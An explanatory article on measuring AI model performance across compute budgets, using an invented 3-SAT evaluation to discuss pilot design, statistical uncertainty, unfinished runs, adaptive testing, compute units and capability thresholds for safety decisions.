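The tester chooses 3-SAT because a program can generate solvable formulas of any size and check any answer immediately. Each formula has about 4.27 clauses per variable, near the ratio at which random formulas are hardest to solve. Each is also built around a hidden solution that can't be found by counting how often each variable appears with and without negation. The difficulty index is the number of variables, with starting levels of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. To check the index, the tester runs a standard solver on a sample from each level and confirms that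 the number of conflicts rises with the number of variables.

The budgets are 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 output tokens per problem. The model can't run code, since solver software could solve all of these formulas almost instantly. It makes one attempt at each problem and submits one answer without feedback, so it can't use the tester's verifier to rule out wrong answers. The tester states in the prompt that a solution exists.

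The tester could run each problem once with a million tokens and record when the model reaches its answer, or start a new run for each budget. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, points out that these methods are comparable only if the model's expectations about the budget don't affect how it works. A person given a week for a task starts differently from someone given a day. METR recommends telling the model its budget, though it is unclear how much difference this makes. Separate runs require little extra compute here, because the three budgets total 1.11 million tokens per problem, only 11% more than the largest alone.

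Many models also have an effort setting, and a high setting can make a model run out of a small budget. In the experiments by Hariri and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss-20b hit a limit of 81,920 tokens in 16% of its high-effort answers and in none of its low-effort ones. The tester therefore uses a lower effort setting with the 10,000-token budget.

### The pilot and the main run

A pilot with ten problems per cell takes 180 runs and at most 66.6 million tokens. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, it would cost at most $2,664. The table shows how many of the ten problems in each cell the model solved.

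| Variables | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 18 cells are all successes or all failures, so they give little information about where the model's limit is. The tester drops them and adds three cells at intermediate sizes, which take little compute to run. The tester does not report a success rate of zero for the all-failure cells, because a model with a 26% success rate would still fail ten problems in a row about one time in 20.

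The main run uses 90 new problems per cell. Reusing the pilot's problems would introduce a bias, since the tester kept those cells partly because of how the model happened to do on them. These are the numbers solved out of 90:

| Variables | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 66 | – | – |
| 20 | 39 | – | – |
| 25 | 16 | 72 | – |
| 30 | – | 48 | 86 |
| 40 | – | 8 | 56 |
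| 50 | – | – | 11 |

The main run uses at most 299.7 million tokens, which cost $11,988, and 90% of that goes to the right-hand column. The pilot brings the total to $14,652. Running 90 problems in each of the original 18 cells would have cost up to $23,976.

The tester then fits one curve to all nine cells. If n is the number of variables and h is the size that the model solves half the time, the fitted probability of success is

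1 / (1 + e^((n − h)/4)), with h = 19 + 11.5 × log₁₀(budget / 10,000).

This puts h at 19 variables for the smallest budget, 30.5 for the middle one and 42 for the largest. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 11.5 variables (95% confidence interval about 10.6 to 12.4), so each extra variable takes about 22% more tokens. A model that wrote out every assignment would gain only 3.3 variables per tenfold increase. This model does better, but it could still be running an efficient search.

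### How uncertain is one cell?

The standard error of a success rate p measured on N problems is √(p(1 − p) / N). If a model solves 45 of 90, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving that interval takes four times as many problems. Running 360 problems for a single cell in the right-hand column would cost up to $14,400.

Comparing models requires even more data. If two models each have a true success rate of 50% and each gets its own 90 problems, their scores can differ by 15 points by chance. Giving both models the same problems usually reduces this chance difference, because an unusually easy or hard set of formulas then tends to raise or lower both scores.

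Repeating problems is less informative than drawing new ones. Five attempts at each of 18 problems make 90 runs, but if the model always solves some of those problems and never solves the others, the repeats add no information. The margin of error is then 23 points, compared with 10 for 90 different problems.

### Runs that end without an answer

The tester also has to decide how to count runs that hit the budget before giving an answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives three responses by the small model Qwen3-8B to one competition problem, which was to find the least odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. In one, the model gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. In the third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the 4,096-token limit, so nobody knows whether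 it would have been right.

Leaving out the unfinished runs can make a score move in the wrong direction. Suppose that the 40-variable cells break down like this:

| Budget | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Share solved | Share correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 8 | 1 | 81 | 9% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 56 | 14 | 20 | 62% | 80% |

With the larger budget, the model solves seven times as many problems, but its accuracy among finished runs falls because only the runs that went smoothly finished within the smaller budget. The share of problems solved is the right score for a stated budget, and the number of unfinished runs limits how much that score could rise with more tokens. With 20 runs unfinished at a million tokens, the score could reach 84% if all of them turned out to be correct.

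Statisticians call an unfinished run censored, like a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. Jiang and colleagues use a method for such data that estimates, at each token count, the fraction of runs still going that finish correctly and the fraction that finish wrongly. From these rates they calculate the shares of runs that would be correct, wrong and unfinished at any budget up to the limit.

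To see how this works, suppose the tester can't afford to finish all the million-token runs. After 100,000 tokens, 8 of 90 have ended correctly, 1 wrongly, and 81 are still going. The tester picks 27 of the 81 at random and continues them, and 16 end correctly. The estimated success rate at a million tokens is then

8/90 + (81/90) × (16/27) = 62%.

The random choice is essential. If the tester continued the 27 most promising runs and 24 succeeded, the same formula would give 89%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore accepts a stopped run as censored only if the limit was fixed in advance and didn't depend on how the run was going. It also excludes runs that ended because a program couldn't read the model's output, since those failures have a different cause.

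### Placing problems where they tell the most

In the statistical model used for adaptive tests, the information a problem provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. That product is 0.25 at 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%, so one problem that the model solves half the time provides about as much information as five that it solves 95% of the time, or 25 that it solves 99% of the time.

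By this measure, the invented main run used 90 of its problems inefficiently. These had 30 variables and a budget of a million tokens, and their success rate was about 95%. The same number of problems at 45 variables, where the fitted rate is 32%, would have provided nearly five times as much information about h. They would also have used more tokens, because a model often finishes an easy problem well within its budget.

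An adaptive test makes such adjustments automatically. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the most informative remaining problem. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, used this method to rank models on tasks such as summarizing and translating. Their program stops testing two models next to each other in the ranking once it can rank them with 95% confidence. Until then, it gives more problems to whichever model is cheaper to run. With 2% of the full testing budget, its rankings had a correlation of 0.75 with those from the full benchmarks, 0.13 higher than with random selection.

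The 2% leaves out the work of first measuring how hard each question is. The method's savings make up for that work only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A generated ladder can avoid most of this work if the generator's settings reliably predict difficulty.

Adaptive testing makes the raw score nearly meaningless, because weak and strong models may both solve about half of the problems they get. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes that the pass rate on the selected questions may differ from the rate on the full benchmark. The tester should instead report the estimated ability or, in the invented example, the size h. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, adds that testing in rounds takes longer, and that results are harder to compare and reproduce when each model gets a different sequence of problems.

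### What should count as compute?

A larger model generally does more arithmetic per token, so giving two models the same number of tokens doesn't give them the same compute. Open models that Willison (2026) discusses range from 27 billion to 1.7 trillion parameters, a factor of 63. The difference in arithmetic per token is usually smaller than the difference in parameter count, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but it can still be large.

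Counting floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer carries out, solves this problem for open models. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) plots accuracy against operations because its models are looped transformers, which do work that a token count misses. Outsiders can't count operations for most leading models because the developers don't publish the models' size or design.

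Dollars are a practical alternative unit, and using them can reverse a comparison. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance on a broad index, but cost more overall because each token cost 2.5 times as much. A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users* reports that rereading stored text cost a quarter as much with Claude Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5, yet Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task at maximum effort because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

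Results in dollars also go out of date. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarizes a talk whose speaker estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100 within 6 to 18 months. Part of that fall comes from better models and part from cheaper tokens, but cheaper tokens alone can change a result. In the invented evaluation, $40 buys a million tokens and h is 42 variables. If the same model's price fell by a factor of ten, $40 would buy ten million tokens, and h would rise to 53.5 if the fitted line continued that far. Publishing token counts along with the price and date lets readers redo this calculation.

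Elapsed time matters to someone waiting for an answer, but it depends on the hardware and its load. Ten attempts run in parallel can take as long as one while using ten times the tokens. Counting actions suits games and physical tasks in which extra moves are a disadvantage, but as ARC-AGI-3 shows, it leaves out any thinking between moves.

The total should include everything used to produce the answer, whatever the unit. Hariri and colleagues count discarded attempts and the work of any model that scores or selects answers, and METR adds the cost of running experiments. In the invented example, the only extra work is checking each answer against the clauses, which takes almost no computer time.

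The tester should also report how much compute the model used, because a model may stop long before its limit. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, describes a ten-hour test in which models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after two to four hours on average. Low compute use doesn't always mean that the model gave up, however. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs of the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more of their computing budget, with a rank correlation of 0.55, but every run that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 of its allowed experiments by using methods that needed less compute.

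### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

The two smaller budgets account for a tenth of the main run's tokens, so predicting the million-token column from them would save most of the money. In the invented results, the prediction works because the values of h lie on a straight line. Even so, predicting h from two columns leaves a margin of error of about 2.6 variables. For formulas with 40 variables, the predicted success rate could be anywhere from 46% to 76%.

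Real results may not follow a straight line. METR describes two common patterns: each tenfold increase in the token budget either adds the same number of points to the score or multiplies it by the same factor. If a model scores 20% with 10,000 tokens and 40% with 100,000, the first pattern predicts 60% at a million and the second predicts 80%. Both patterns fit the first two scores perfectly, and the curve could also level off at 45%. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's time horizons found that difficulty didn't rise as steadily as METR assumed in its curve, which is a reason not to assume a convenient shape here.

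The Hex experiment is the most successful so far, but it studied training compute in a single game, not language models that reason for longer. Jiang and colleagues predict pass@k fairly well for up to ten attempts, but only within the token limit they tested.

A forecast from the start of a run can at least help decide which runs to continue. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to predict how training runs would end after seeing the first 20% of each. It reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run from each group to continue, the result came close to the best in the group and took about two-thirds less compute than finishing them all. Choosing the best of several similar runs is easier than predicting whether a model will solve a new problem with ten times the tokens. AISI lists the latter as an open question and is working on methods to answer it.

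### One score or a curve?

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI argued that testers should publish performance over a range of compute budgets instead of one score. For comparisons over time, they want models tested under the same rules and at matched budgets, including large ones, because newer models often show their advantage only at large budgets. Testers should also state whether a model could resubmit, what feedback it received and how it divided its compute among attempts. It also helps to look at individual tasks, because AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of them, which an average hides.

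Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, makes much the same case in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a conference talk. He argues that single-number benchmarks obscure both capabilities and trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute, and wants developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic uses that involve a lot of compute.

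There are good reasons to publish a single score instead of a full curve. The expensive end of the curve takes most of the budget, so a small group may have to choose between measuring a full curve for one model and one score each for ten models. METR says that a single score is fine if results barely change with spending, as on HealthBench. Someone who pays a few cents per question also has little use for a score achieved at $40 per question.

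A single number can also be more useful than a curve for a practical decision. METR describes cost-of-pass, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At 40 variables, an attempt with 100,000 tokens costs up to $4 and succeeds 8 times in 90, so a solution costs about $45. With a million tokens per attempt, a solution costs about $64. A user with a verifier might therefore do better to retry the short attempts, even though only 9% succeed. This assumes that retries are independent and that every formula is equally hard.

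For the invented evaluation, a short statement could report both the model's performance at one token budget and how it improves with more tokens: "Without code or feedback, the model solved half of the formulas with 42 variables at a million output tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens added 11.5 variables (95% interval 10.6 to 12.4), with no sign of leveling off." The tester would publish this with the table of results, the counts of unfinished attempts, the model's version, effort settings and price, and the generator's code.

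### What developers and testers publish

By late 2026, evaluators commonly report more than a single score but less than a full curve. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, sets out the rules for an index of nine evaluations. The index generally counts only a model's first answer and lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows, so the budgets are not matched. Some agent tasks limit every model to the same number of turns, such as 500. Since June, the company has also published each model's average cost, time and output tokens per task, which lets it compare the cost of equal scores. In November, it reported that Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task.

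Developers are inconsistent about reporting how scores change with compute. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic published four charts of score against average cost per task, according to the website claudefa.st. Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2 mostly gives one score per benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says Astra used "substantially fewer output tokens", which makes the gain more impressive but doesn't show how either model would perform with more tokens.

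Academic papers are often worse at reporting inference cost. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that well-known papers on agent benchmarks disclosed essentially nothing about it. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a better method or more spending produced a gain.

### When a score decides a release

These choices matter most when a developer uses a score to decide what safeguards a model needs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which triggered new internal safeguards and a phased release.

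Suppose a developer promises such measures for any model that solves half the problems on the 40-variable rung. The invented model would be far below that threshold with 100,000 tokens, solving 9%, and above it with a million, solving 62%. Testing with too few tokens can also understate a model's abilities in cybersecurity, where AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite only with budgets of ten million tokens or more.

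The budget for a safety test should depend on who might misuse the model. McFadyen and colleagues note that large budgets show what well-resourced groups could do, while small ones show what people with little money could do. The test should also give the model only the feedback that would be available in real use. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so a cybersecurity test can reasonably report this to the model. Someone asking for help with an open-ended research problem often has no such check, so a test that reveals which answers are correct could overstate the danger.

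If scores are still rising at the largest compute budget the tester can afford, a score below the threshold doesn't show that the model is safe to release. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops letting a model solve new tasks. Until a test reaches that point, a developer could require scores to be below the threshold by some margin, and widen the margin if token prices are likely to fall while the model is in use.
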